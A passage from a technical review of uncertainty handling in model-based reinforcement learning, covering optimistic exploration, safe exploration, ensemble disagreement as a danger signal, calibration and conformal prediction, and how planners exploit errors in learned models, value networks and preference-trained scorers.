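where β sets the width of the confidence range. If the model predicts an angle of 40 degrees with a σ of 5 and β is 2, the planner may assume any angle from 30 to 50 degrees. Curi and colleagues call the η values hallucinated controls. They cost nothing, so an ordinary planner can optimise them together with the real actions, but the controller executes only the real ones.

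This optimism applies only to uncertainty about the model. The planner still averages over the noise, whereas MPPI, when interpreted as risk-seeking, gives extra weight to favourable noise such as lucky gusts. Optimism about the model is useful because it can be tested. If the true system lies within the confidence range, the predicted result of the best optimistic plan is at least as good as anything the system can achieve. If the plan then performs as predicted, no better plan was available, and if it does worse, the new data narrow the confidence range where the model was wrong.

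In the pendulum experiment, every method succeeded when there was no penalty on effort. With a penalty of 0.1, the averaging planner succeeded only some of the time, and with a penalty of 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded. H-UCRL also learned faster on the half-cheetah, even without a penalty. It made no difference on two robot-arm tasks with quadratic costs, because those costs guide the arm towards the goal from anywhere. When Curi and colleagues changed one of these tasks to give a reward only near the target, H-UCRL again did better.

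### What the theory guarantees

The guarantee concerns regret, which is the total shortfall over all episodes compared with the best possible policy. For models based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts a mean and an uncertainty at every point, Curi and colleagues prove that regret can grow more slowly than the number of episodes. The average shortfall per episode then shrinks towards zero. Their proof needs three main conditions:

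- The dynamics, the rewards and the policies vary smoothly, without sudden jumps.
- The model is calibrated, which means that with high probability the truth stays within βσ of the mean prediction for every state and action throughout learning.
- The system returns to a known starting state after every episode.

Contact breaks the first condition, so the theorem lends little support to optimism in tasks like Push-T. The second condition is hard to meet with neural networks, which are not calibrated in general. Curi and colleagues used ensembles of neural networks in most of their experiments. The bound also grows exponentially with episode length.

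*Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2023) uses the same planner without any task. Its algorithm, OPAX, chooses plans that visit the states where the model is most uncertain. The paper proves that, for common types of Gaussian process, this uncertainty eventually vanishes everywhere the system can reach. In simulation, models trained this way handled new tasks much better than models that H-UCRL had trained for a single task. However, planners that sought uncertain states without optimistic predictions usually did about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from seeking those states rather than from the hallucinated controls.

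### Simpler and milder optimism

Planning with hallucinated controls takes a lot of computation. A simulated humanoid with 21 real controls and 67 state variables would need 88 controls in all. In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) replace the hallucinated controls with a bonus much like RAZER's exploration bonus. Their planner predicts with the mean model and adds λ times the epistemic uncertainty to the reward at each step. They prove that, under similar assumptions, the error in a plan's predicted reward is at most proportional to the uncertainty along its path. With a large enough λ, the reward plus the bonus is therefore an optimistic estimate, and regret again grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

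The method also taught a real radio-controlled car to drift into a parking space within 20 attempts, with a reward only near the goal. Without the bonus, the same system learned the manoeuvre in one of five runs and in the others learned to stay still. In simulation, with a reward that guided the car all the way to the goal, the bonus made little difference.

Too much optimism is harmful even for learning. An optimistic estimate has to exceed the true value but stay close to it. Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that estimation errors cause far more trouble with neural networks than in small problems where a table can list every state.

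Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, build optimism into the model itself by biasing its training slightly towards transitions that lead to high reward. A weight of 0.0001 on this bias improved performance on several tasks with rare rewards, but a weight of 0.1 reduced it sharply. Their main result is a rise in the average score on 26 Atari games from 97% to 153% of human level, but two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for nearly all of that gain, and on Krull the median run got worse.

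### When a failure cannot be undone

Both arguments depend on the assumption that the system survives its mistakes. In Push-T, the controller can plan another push after a bad one. In the theory behind H-UCRL, a crash spoils only one episode, because the next begins with an intact machine. A controller with low regret can therefore still crash. If the owner has only one drone, a crash in the unfamiliar courtyard ends the learning that was supposed to justify the risk.

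Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a formal version of this objection in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their theorem concerns agents that are certain to behave optimally in the long run in any environment a computer could simulate. An agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal if it does the best it can from there. Such agents have to keep trying everything to be sure they have missed nothing. As a result, unless the environment offers nearly perfect rewards for ever, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently out of reach. If that event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

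The theorem applies to agents that rule out almost nothing in advance. A drone's designers already know that it should not fly into walls, so the drone doesn't have to learn this by trying. Cohen and colleagues also use outside knowledge. Their agent leaves exploration to a mentor and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor does.

The learning argument also fails if nobody retrains the model. The earlier tests kept LeWorldModel fixed, and rewarding predicted variance lowered success.

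A planner can also be optimistic about what it will learn while staying pessimistic about safety. *ActSafe* (As et al., 2024) considers only policies whose expected safety cost stays within a set limit under every plausible model, then picks the one expected to yield the most informative data. On a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole, it explored without violating the safety limits, while OPAX violated them, but this caution lowered ActSafe's final reward.

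ActSafe needs at least one policy already known to be safe to start from. In the tests with camera images, As and colleagues replaced this with 200,000 steps of initial data collection during which safety violations did not count. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real machine someone would have to supervise those steps or accept any damage.

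## Does predicted uncertainty mark danger?

Penalising predicted uncertainty prevents accidents only if the uncertain plans are also the dangerous ones. This is often true near a cliff edge. But a drone's drift over an open field is harmless even though it is hard to predict, and a collision with a wall two metres ahead is dangerous even though it is easy to predict.

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested in simulation whether predicted uncertainty marks danger. Collisions became more frequent as the penalty on uncertainty grew, while penalties based on the obstacles made collisions much rarer.

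### More penalty, more collisions

The robot has to reach a goal in a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. Its lidar measures the distance to the nearest surface in 32 directions, but it has no sensor that measures how the obstacles are moving. A collision ends the episode. At every step, the planner samples 50 plans of ten steps each and executes the first action of the plan with the lowest score. The score is the distance left to the goal at the end of the plan, plus a small penalty for control effort, plus λ times a risk term.

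Wang kept the model and the planner fixed and compared four risk terms:

- Ensemble disagreement: the standard deviation between the predictions of three networks, averaged over the plan.
- Lidar distance: a penalty that grows as the plan's smallest predicted distance to an obstacle shrinks.
- Time to collision: a penalty that grows the sooner the plan brings the robot within 0.4 metres of an obstacle.
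- Collision predictor: the summed collision probabilities along the plan, from a small network trained on past collisions.

Every setting used the same 200 episodes, with the same starting positions, goals and obstacles. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Risk term | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
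| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Lidar distance | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The proposed explanation is that disagreement and danger are high in different places. The networks disagree where the next state is hard to predict, for instance because training data are sparse. Collisions happen at the edges of obstacles, where a small change in action can turn a near miss into a crash. Across about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones.

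According to Wang, moving obstacles are predictable once the lidar has detected them, so the three networks disagree little near them. The penalty on disagreement then pushes the robot from open but poorly known ground into well-predicted places, including narrow gaps between obstacles. The networks can also agree because they lack the same information. If none receives an obstacle's speed, all three may make the same wrong guess about where it will be.

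### How much the experiment shows

The rise from 26% to 34% is 16 extra collisions in 200 episodes. If the two groups of episodes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time (z ≈ 1.75). Both settings used the same episodes, so a paired test could be more sensitive. The rise would be significant at the 5% level if no more than 66 episodes changed their outcome, but Wang gives a paired test only for disagreement against the collision predictor. The gap in that comparison, 34% against 14%, is far too large for chance. The evidence is strong that the disagreement penalty failed to protect the robot, but weaker that it did harm.

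The correlations don't explain harm either. The abstract calls disagreement "anti-correlated with safety", but a dangerous state had higher disagreement than a safe one only about 60% of the time, slightly better than chance. A penalty based on such a weak signal would be useless, so something else would have to happen for it to cause collisions, such as longer trips that give the moving obstacles more chances to hit the robot. The correlations are also between states that the robot visited, while the planner compares 50 plans that start from the same state.

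Disagreement among only three networks is a noisy measurement. Even if their predictions were independent draws, the standard deviation of the three would typically be off by about half for any single state variable.

A larger limitation is that the baseline has no obstacle cost. At λ = 0, the planner's cost includes only the distance to the goal and the control effort. The three successful risk terms supply the missing obstacle cost. Lidar distance nearly defines a collision, and the planner computes it from the obstacles' current positions, so its success is unsurprising. The experiment therefore shows that disagreement can't replace an obstacle cost, but not whether it would help a planner that already has one.

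It also conflicts less with RAZER's successes than it seems to. RAZER improved its results by penalising aleatoric uncertainty. The networks in this ensemble output no noise estimate, so the penalty here covered only epistemic uncertainty, which RAZER rewards.

The collision predictor is the fairer comparison, and its lead is consistent with CARL's comparison, where predicted catastrophes worked better than low predicted rewards. But the predictor's listed inputs are the robot's position, heading, velocities and action, with no lidar reading, although the obstacles are placed at random in every episode. It is hard to see how a network with those inputs could recognise a nearby obstacle, let alone rank dangerous states above safe ones 97% of the time. Other figures are also inconsistent. The three-network ensemble collided in 38% of episodes in an earlier comparison without any risk term,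 but in 26% here. And 200 training episodes of at most 200 steps can yield at most 40,000 transitions, not the stated 57,000.

Wang limits the claim to partly observed settings with abrupt costs, and expects uncertainty penalties to give more sensible results where the robot observes everything and the dynamics are smooth. In an appendix to this workshop paper, Wang adds that the effect disappears without hidden motion or without the sharp collision boundary. But the robustness tests the appendix refers to never vary the uncertainty penalty. They measure whether more accurate models lead to better plans, which they mostly don't. Halving the prediction error lowered the collision rate from 14% to 12%.

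### A spread of the wrong size

A model is calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. For a Gaussian prediction, 68% of the errors should fall within one predicted standard deviation and 95% within two. All four kinds of model in that study passed a calibration check, so their predicted uncertainty was apparently about the right size, but it was still a poor guide to danger. In other systems, the size is wrong as well.

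Far from the training data, there is little reason to expect predicted variance to rise with danger. PETS clamps the variance to rule out absurd values, but the model could still predict as little variance for an unfamiliar, windy courtyard as for the calmest recorded flight.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured calibration over long rollouts of the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. A follow-up system, RWM-U, trains a policy inside the simulator and subtracts the disagreement among five networks from the reward. On ten recorded episodes of 20 seconds, disagreement ranked the prediction errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over the first 100 steps, but it was far too small. Only 16% of the errors were within one standard deviation at the first step, and 4.6% over 100 steps. To reach 68%, the spread would have to be 6.6 times as large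 at one step and 31 times as large over 100.

Part of the shortfall comes from the architecture. The five networks share most of their layers, including 89% of each network's parameters, so their predictions can differ only in how they process the shared layers' output. The released code also feeds the average of the five predictions back into the model at every step, which stops disagreement from building up along the rollout. When Singh rolled out each network on its own predictions, as TS∞ does, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

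The model's noise estimate fails for a different reason. The Robotic World Model doesn't train its variances with the loss that PETS uses. It draws a random sample from the predicted Gaussian and penalises its squared error, which on average equals

(mean prediction − true value)² + variance.

Training can always reduce this loss by shrinking the predicted variance, so the loss is lowest when the variance is zero. On synthetic data with known noise, a model trained with this loss predicted a spread 22 times too small, while one trained with a likelihood loss like that of PETS came within about 2% of the true spread. RWM-U doesn't use the noise estimate in its penalty, but if a planner applied RAZER's aleatoric penalty to such a model, the penalty would be almost zero.

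If the predicted spread were too small by a constant factor, the designer of a planner that only adds a penalty could largely correct for it by raising the penalty's weight. An error that grows from 6.6-fold to 31-fold is harder to correct this way, because the late steps of a plan would still be penalised too little. With a limit on failure probability, even a constant error is a problem. Suppose a drone will pass 1 metre from a wall on average, with a true standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The chance of a collision is 2.3%, so a planner with a 1% limit should reject the plan. If the predicted standard deviation is 6.6 times too small, the wall appears to be 13 standard deviations away and the predicted chance of a collision is practically zero.

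Singh trained no policy, so how much this miscalibration costs a controller is unknown, and the data cover one robot walking on flat ground.

### Good ranking only on familiar ground

Disagreement may also become worse at ranking predictions by their error when a planner tries unusual actions. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, compared disagreement with prediction error for five image-based models of the half-cheetah. The rank correlation was 0.678 when the situations and actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 when they came from random behaviour. A follow-up test varied the starting situation and the actions separately, and the ranking got worse as either became less familiar.

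This matters for sampling-based planners because many of the plans they sample, especially early in a CEM search, look nothing like the training data. Disagreement would then be least informative where a cautious planner most depends on it. Zidan and colleagues read high disagreement as a sign of extrapolation, but low disagreement doesn't rule it out. Vakalis cites a 2026 finding by Berger and colleagues that disagreement can fall along a rollout while the physical error grows.

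A natural fix is to add a term for the distance from the training data. This slightly improved the ranking in the same five models. In two other model families, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, the unchanged term made the ranking slightly worse than disagreement alone, which had correlations of 0.776 and 0.417 respectively. Disagreement can therefore be useful, but its quality has to be measured separately for each model and each kind of behaviour.

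*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) argues that most systems derive their uncertainty from the prediction itself, so it stays low for things the model has never experienced. It proposes learning a measure of doubt from experience, accumulating it along the rollout, and giving doubtful futures less weight in decisions. In tests on four kinds of world model, 17 existing uncertainty measures barely responded, or moved in the wrong direction, when the world changed or the rollout drifted, while the learned measure detected both.

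### Can a model tell the two kinds apart?

RAZER gives aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty opposite signs, which makes sense only if the ensemble can tell them apart. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in neural networks, though their lead over other methods narrows once the individual networks are calibrated. The evidence that ensembles can separate the two kinds of uncertainty is weaker.

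Much of the evidence comes from image classification. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) used a standard formula to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty and found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between the two estimates. Some of this correlation is real, because images that people find ambiguous also tend to be those with the most epistemic uncertainty. Still, an exploration bonus and a noise penalty computed from such closely correlated estimates would largely cancel.

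Models that predict quantities have trouble too, though classifiers may be a hard case because they output only class probabilities, whereas a dynamics network outputs a separate mean and variance. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that work on graphs, which are sets of linked items, and found that the epistemic part of the predicted uncertainty shrank almost to zero in both regression and classification, while the aleatoric part stayed fairly large.

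*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) explains that the split can go wrong when every network makes the same systematic error. The error looks like noise in the data, so the method overestimates aleatoric uncertainty and underestimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose none of a drone's networks can represent the extra lift close to the ground. Their predictions there will be wrong in the same way, and each network will learn a large variance to account for the errors. RAZER would then avoid flying low as if the air there were turbulent, although a better model would remove the uncertainty.

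A reply, *Can we trust our models?* (2026), proves that the spread of a calibrated classifier's predictions can't reveal such a shared error, but argues that the spread can still be trusted locally if the model passes a calibration test.

*Position* (2025), a different paper with the same short title, concerns language-model agents. It reports that aleatoric estimates detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones, and suggests choosing an estimate by how well it performs the task, regardless of whether it is labeled aleatoric or epistemic. For a planner, that means checking which estimate predicts crashes. Wang recommends the same check before using a signal as a penalty.

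The best case for the split in dynamics models comes from Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that particles which pass through randomly chosen networks pick up randomness that the real system doesn't have, so the predicted states spread too widely. Their method, Infoprop, treats each particle as a noisy measurement of where the real system would be. For one variable, with noise variance a² and variance e² between the networks' means, it keeps the fraction

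a² / (a² + e²)

of the particle's deviation from the average prediction, then adds enough fresh noise to restore a total variance of a². In the gusty alley, where the networks agree, the particles keep nearly their whole deviation. In the unfamiliar courtyard, with a = 0.1 and e = 0.5 metres, they keep about 4% of it, and the spread falls from 0.51 to 0.1 metres. Infoprop also tracks how much uncertainty about the real state remains, and ends a rollout when one step or the whole path exceeds a limit.

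On a simulated one-legged hopper, these rollouts stayed close to the real distribution for up to 100 steps, whereas rollouts from two earlier methods stopped after about ten. On a simulated humanoid, policy training became unstable, which Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute mainly to the networks that learn from the rollouts. The method assumes that the model doesn't underestimate the noise and has negligible bias. The Robotic World Model violates the first assumption, and the shared errors that Jiménez and colleagues describe violate the second. Infoprop also produced training data, and a planner would have to use its correction with care. The correction makes the predicted spread in the courtyard small, so the planner could detect that the prediction rests on little data only through the rule for ending rollouts.

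### Recalibration and conformal prediction

If the spread is too wide or too narrow, a designer can correct it with data the model did not train on. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) trains a small function that adjusts predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. If events with a predicted probability of 5% happen 15% of the time, the function turns 5% into 15%.

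One test of recalibration involved ordering perishable goods, using sales records from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. The planner minimised the expected sum of wasted units and unmet demand. Recalibration cut unmet demand from 5.4% to 2.8% of the units shipped and raised waste from 1.0% to 2.2%, which reduced the total by 18%. On the half-cheetah task, a recalibrated version of PETS needed about half as much experience as the previous best method. Both planners were risk-neutral, so better probabilities helped without any penalty for risk.

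Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful for avoiding danger. If 5% of all flights crash, a model that predicts a 5% crash probability for every plan is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish safe plans from deadly ones. Malik and colleagues also concede that a badly calibrated model can work well if it ranks the actions correctly.

If a model's estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty are off by different factors, correcting only their total can't fix both. *CLEAR* (2025) therefore adjusts the ratio between them as well as the overall size, whereas most methods add them one to one.

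Conformal prediction replaces the Gaussian assumption with a margin taken from past errors. For 99 recorded flights and a target of 95%, the margin is the 95th smallest of the 99 prediction errors. The error on the next flight has at least a 95% chance of staying within this margin if all 100 flights are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A planner can violate this condition because it searches for plans unlike those already flown.

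Singh tried a similar correction, with a separate multiplier for each prediction horizon. When fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth, the correction brought the released model's one-standard-deviation coverage close to 68% at every horizon. Two-standard-deviation coverage over 100 steps reached only 84% instead of 95%, because very large errors, which matter most to a risk-averse planner, were more common than in a Gaussian distribution. For models tested on episodes they had never seen, the corrected spread was acceptable in only 72 of 180 checks, even though pooled coverage over 100 steps was 67%.

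*DoublyAware* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the candidate plans themselves. Its planner, which is related to TD-MPC2, controls a simulated humanoid. It combines 24 plans from the trained policy with plans sampled by MPPI, and gives higher scores to plans with lower predicted value. With an error rate of 0.05, it drops the plans that score above the 95% quantile.

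The score does not compare predictions with what the robot actually did. The filter removes roughly the 5% of plans with the worst predicted scores, which MPPI would have given little weight anyway. A dangerous plan passes the filter if the model mistakenly gives it a good score. The statistical guarantee applies to the plans' scores, not to the probability of a fall.

DoublyAware solved six of nine locomotion tasks, including walking, running and steering between poles, but failed at crawling, hurdles and stairs. It also changes how the policy learns, so these results don't isolate the filter's effect. With the filter alone, the robot did better than the full system at crawling and stairs but worse on most other tasks. Nguyen and colleagues report rewards and completed tasks, so it is unclear whether the filter made any plan safer.

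### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would start with a planner that already has an ordinary collision cost, averaged over particles. Separate runs would add a penalty on epistemic uncertainty, a penalty on aleatoric uncertainty, or a collision predictor with the same inputs as the model. Another run would shuffle the disagreement scores among the candidate plans to measure how much harm comes from simply distracting the planner from its goal. Each run would be tested with obstacle speeds visible and hidden, and with hazards in parts of the arena where recorded data is plentiful and where it is sparse. Repeating the runs with a recalibrated spread would help distinguish errors in the amount of predicted uncertainty from errors in where it appears.

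Because the arena is simulated, the experimenter could also run each of the 50 candidate plans many times from the same state and check whether the penalty ranks them by collision rate. An unpaired comparison needs about 510 episodes per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference such as 26% versus 34%, though pairing could reduce that number.

If Wang is right about the mechanism, the extra collisions should disappear once the obstacle speeds are visible. If the epistemic penalty then outperforms the shuffled one only where hazards lie in places with little recorded data, disagreement indicates unfamiliarity. A designer could then use it to avoid danger only after finding out where the dangers are. If the penalty still adds collisions when every speed is visible, the case against it is much broader than Wang's.

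## Bad luck or model error: what the planner needs protection from

Even if a penalty on predicted uncertainty fails to mark dangerous places, it could still keep the planner away from plans that look good only because the model is wrong.

Plan B is risky even if the model describes it perfectly. Suppose Plan C crosses a yard where someone has strung a cable that is missing from the model. The model predicts a cost of 5 for every particle, but every real flight crashes. Since the predicted costs have no spread, CVaR is 5 at any q and entropic risk is 5 at any θ. Even a planner that is very cautious about bad luck will choose Plan C over Plan A.

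### Why more search makes it worse

Suppose every plan has a true cost of 10, and the model's predictions have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest predicted cost will be about 5 among 100 plans and about 2.3 among 10,000. Using more particles would not change these values.

So far, the chosen plan only turns out worse than predicted, since its real cost is still 10. The search leads to a worse choice when the largest prediction errors are on bad plans. If one plan in a thousand resembles Plan C, with a predicted cost of 0 and a real cost of 100, a search over 100 plans finds such a plan 10% of the time, and a search over 10,000 almost always finds one.

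*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the real system. The paper proves that, on large sets of policies, this is essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks every policy correctly or gives them all the same value. The theorem doesn't quantify the harm from these reversals. Under a relaxed definition of exploitability, the paper derives a horizon within which planning is safe. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared the problem to overfitting in statistics and improved real performance by restricting the search to a smaller class of policies.

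*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes such an error in a planner built on LeWorldModel. The model predicted that a robot arm's failed grasps would "magically" attach the cube to the arm. Retraining the model on the planner's failures, and then retraining the planner, raised success on the harder tasks from 83.4% to 88.6%. With another world model, success rose from 66.6% to 84.8%.

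*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) traces one CEM search on the block-pushing task. The search brought the predicted cost below that of the expert's own actions, from 4.75 to 4.40, while its largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's largest. The paper's planner also decodes the predicted latent state into physical quantities and requires those to match the goal. It starts from actions like those in the data and clips the result to the permitted range. Mean success over four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%, though this is the effect of the whole system. The decoder reads the same predicted state as the original cost, so it can't detect an error in the prediction.

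Direct evidence that extra search causes failures is more limited. In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) varied only the number of improvement rounds for one planning decision. With 4, 8 and 12 rounds, the robot succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases, respectively. In both cases that changed from success to failure, the planner had used the extra rounds to find a plan with a much lower predicted cost. Both cases came from the same scene, so this evidence is largely anecdotal.

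### Errors in the value network

Planners with short horizons depend heavily on their value networks. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added MPPI to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts through a trained policy without planning. MR.Q's normalised reward on one group of simulated tasks fell from 1.46 to 0.67, although its dynamics model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, which usually benefits from planning.

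They trace the loss to overestimated values. The planner chooses the actions that go into the training data, but the value network's training targets use the actions that the policy would have chosen. The data contain few of those actions, so estimates that are too high go uncorrected, and the planner then favors plans with overestimated values. They therefore train ten value networks and use the lowest estimate, both in training and in scoring plans, which raised the reward to 1.54. When the planner scored plans with the mean instead, and training still used the lowest estimate, the reward fell by 0.33 on those tasks and by 0.19 on humanoid tasks with hands, but barely changed on two other groups.

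Evers and colleagues instead average eight estimates for each plan, one from each pairing of EfficientTDMPC's four dynamics networks and two value networks. If the estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, the error of their average would have a standard deviation of 0.7, and the highest-scoring of 100 equally good plans would look 1.8 too good instead of 5. The real reduction is smaller because the pairings share networks, and averaging doesn't remove errors that all the networks make.

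To test whether averaging reduces exploitation, Evers and colleagues planned twice from each of 512 recorded states, once with a single pairing of networks and once with the average. They then ran both plans in the simulator. Plans optimised against a single pairing had very high predicted rewards but often did worse in the simulator than the policy's own action. With the average, the predicted advantage was smaller and closer to the advantage measured in the simulator. The simulator covered only three steps, and the learned value networks again estimated the return after that, so the test could miss errors that those networks share.

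Adding four dynamics networks to the baseline agent improved its average performance during training by 22% on five tasks, and adding eight improved it by 33%. In an earlier test on four tasks, Evers and colleagues could not clearly separate the ensemble's effect from chance.

### Penalising disagreement while acting

EfficientTDMPC penalises disagreement only when it makes training targets for its policy. The agent plans again from old states in its records and trains its policy to imitate the new plans. On tasks that can end early, such as when a humanoid falls, this replanning lowers a plan's predicted reward by about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the eight estimates.

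Evers and colleagues tested whether an agent that penalises disagreement during replanning should also penalise it while acting. The additional penalty gave no benefit on four humanoid tasks, with five random seeds per setting.

The likely explanation is that the agent gets feedback only on the plans it executes. If it executes a plan that it wrongly rated as good, the poor result enters the data and corrects the networks. It never executes the plans it makes from old states, so a mistake there passes into the policy uncorrected. By this reasoning, the null result holds for agents that keep learning and can tolerate a fall. The test also changed planning during both training and evaluation, so a loss of exploration could have hidden a gain in reliability.

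The planner in *Beyond Policy Alignment* (September 2026) does penalise disagreement while acting. It measures the standard deviation u of its value networks' estimates at the end of each rollout and subtracts ηu from the estimated value. The weight η is about 0.25 when disagreement is typical of recent plans and approaches 0.5 when it is unusually high. Removing this penalty lowered average reward from 387 to 206 on a balancing task and from 466 to 296 on a hurdles task.

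These figures are weak evidence because each is an average over three seeds, and the full system's standard deviations were 255 and 200. The two tasks were also the ones where the full system had improved most over its baseline, so a lucky seed would have made a task more likely to be chosen. On the hurdles task, removing a different component raised the reward to 530.

The results are compatible if a penalty applied while acting helps only when nothing else corrects the value estimates. The September planner has no penalised replanning, so its acting penalty may make the correction that EfficientTDMPC makes during replanning. Chang and colleagues' ablation doesn't fit this account well, because taking the minimum inside the planner mattered even though training already used a minimum.

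### A scorer learned from human preferences

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) isolated errors in the cost function. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Bakshi and Bose gave MPPI the true simulator as its model, which ruled out prediction errors, and replaced the reward with a network trained on pairs of recorded clips. For each pair, a person or a synthetic judge had chosen the better clip. At each step, MPPI drew 256 plans around the actions of a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour.

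The table gives the true reward per episode. Gentle search has a high λ and hard search a very low one. The cautious ensemble takes the mean of five scorers' scores and subtracts their standard deviation.

| Planner | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate-slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planning | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
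| Gentle search, learned scorer | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search, learned scorer | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

On the cheetah task, planning with the true reward gained 568 points over the cloned policy. With the learned scorer, gentle search gained 68 points, about 12% as much, and hard search scored below the cloned policy. On the other tasks in the table, standard search with the learned scorer never beat the cloned policy. In other results, search helped on a window-opening task at every number of labels, and using 2,000 synthetic labels instead of 500 stopped it from hurting performance on the drawer task.

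The scorer trained on human labels produced the worst result, although it agreed with 97% of the human judgements held back for testing. With hard search, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. Control experiments suggest that the cause was the 55 pairs out of 300 that the person could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose ordered every pair by true reward, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs, but when they left out those 55 pairs, it never opened. A planner comparing 256 variations on one plan has to rank close alternatives, and a test on easy pairs doesn't measure how well a scorer does this. The scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true rewards.

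### What the worst-case rule guarantees

Bakshi and Bose derive a rule for how hard to search. Give each candidate plan a weight w, scaled so that the weights average 1. Equal weights mean no search. If e is the scorer's error on a plan and ē is the average error, then

predicted gain − true gain = average of (w − 1)(e − ē),

where both gains are relative to the average candidate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this difference is at most σs, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and s is the standard deviation of the weights. The planner can therefore guarantee a true gain of at least the predicted gain minus σs.

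Suppose the 256 scores follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. The top plan scores about 2.8 above average, but putting all the weight on it makes s about 16, so the guaranteed gain is 2.8 − 0.5 × 16 = −5.2. Sharing the weight equally among the top quarter of the plans gives a predicted gain of 1.27 and an s of 1.73, so the guaranteed gain is 1.27 − 0.5 × 1.73 ≈ 0.4. With more candidates, the guaranteed gain for the single top plan gets worse, because s grows with the square root of their number while the top score rises only slowly.

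The best guarantee comes from weights that rise linearly, rather than exponentially, with the score above a cut-off, where σ sets the slope. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no choice of weights can guarantee a gain, and the rule weights all plans equally. In tests at 2,042 states where the rule used the true σ, it never did worse than the average candidate. Standard hard search gained more on average in most settings but lost heavily at its worst states.

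The guarantee covers only the weighted choice among plans at one state, whereas MPPI executes an average of those plans and then moves to another state. The guarantee is also relative to the average noisy candidate, which is usually worse than the cloned policy.

In practice, σ has to be estimated. Disagreement among the five scorers understated it by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels share mistakes. Under the calibrated rule, a judge instead ranks the two candidates in each of 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates. If the scorer agrees with the judge on a share c of the pairs, the estimated correlation is ρ = sin(π(c − ½)), and σ is the spread of the scores times √(1 − ρ²). At 75% agreement, ρ and √(1 − ρ²) are both 0.71. At 50% agreement, ρ is 0 and the planner stops searching.

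With a judge that used the true rewards, this was the safest fix tested. The drawer opened and the plate reached its goal in every run. Most of that safety came from searching very little, and the cloned policy alone scored higher on both arm tasks.

The rule can't detect a bias that the judge shares with the scorer. When the person who had labelled the training pairs also ranked the 100 calibration pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With a second person as judge, it opened in all 10. Correcting for the many pairs that the first person had called ties also led to the drawer opening in all 10 runs.

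Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most. When half of the 500 synthetic labels went to clips from the planner's episodes, hard search on the drawer scored 834 instead of 504. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, above that of the cloned policy. The ensemble penalty alone worked on the drawer with synthetic labels but failed with human labels and on plate-slide. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the scorers disagree when the planner reaches states they overrate, but agree when it chooses between plans based on small differences that are mostly noise.

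### Plausible videos, poor decisions

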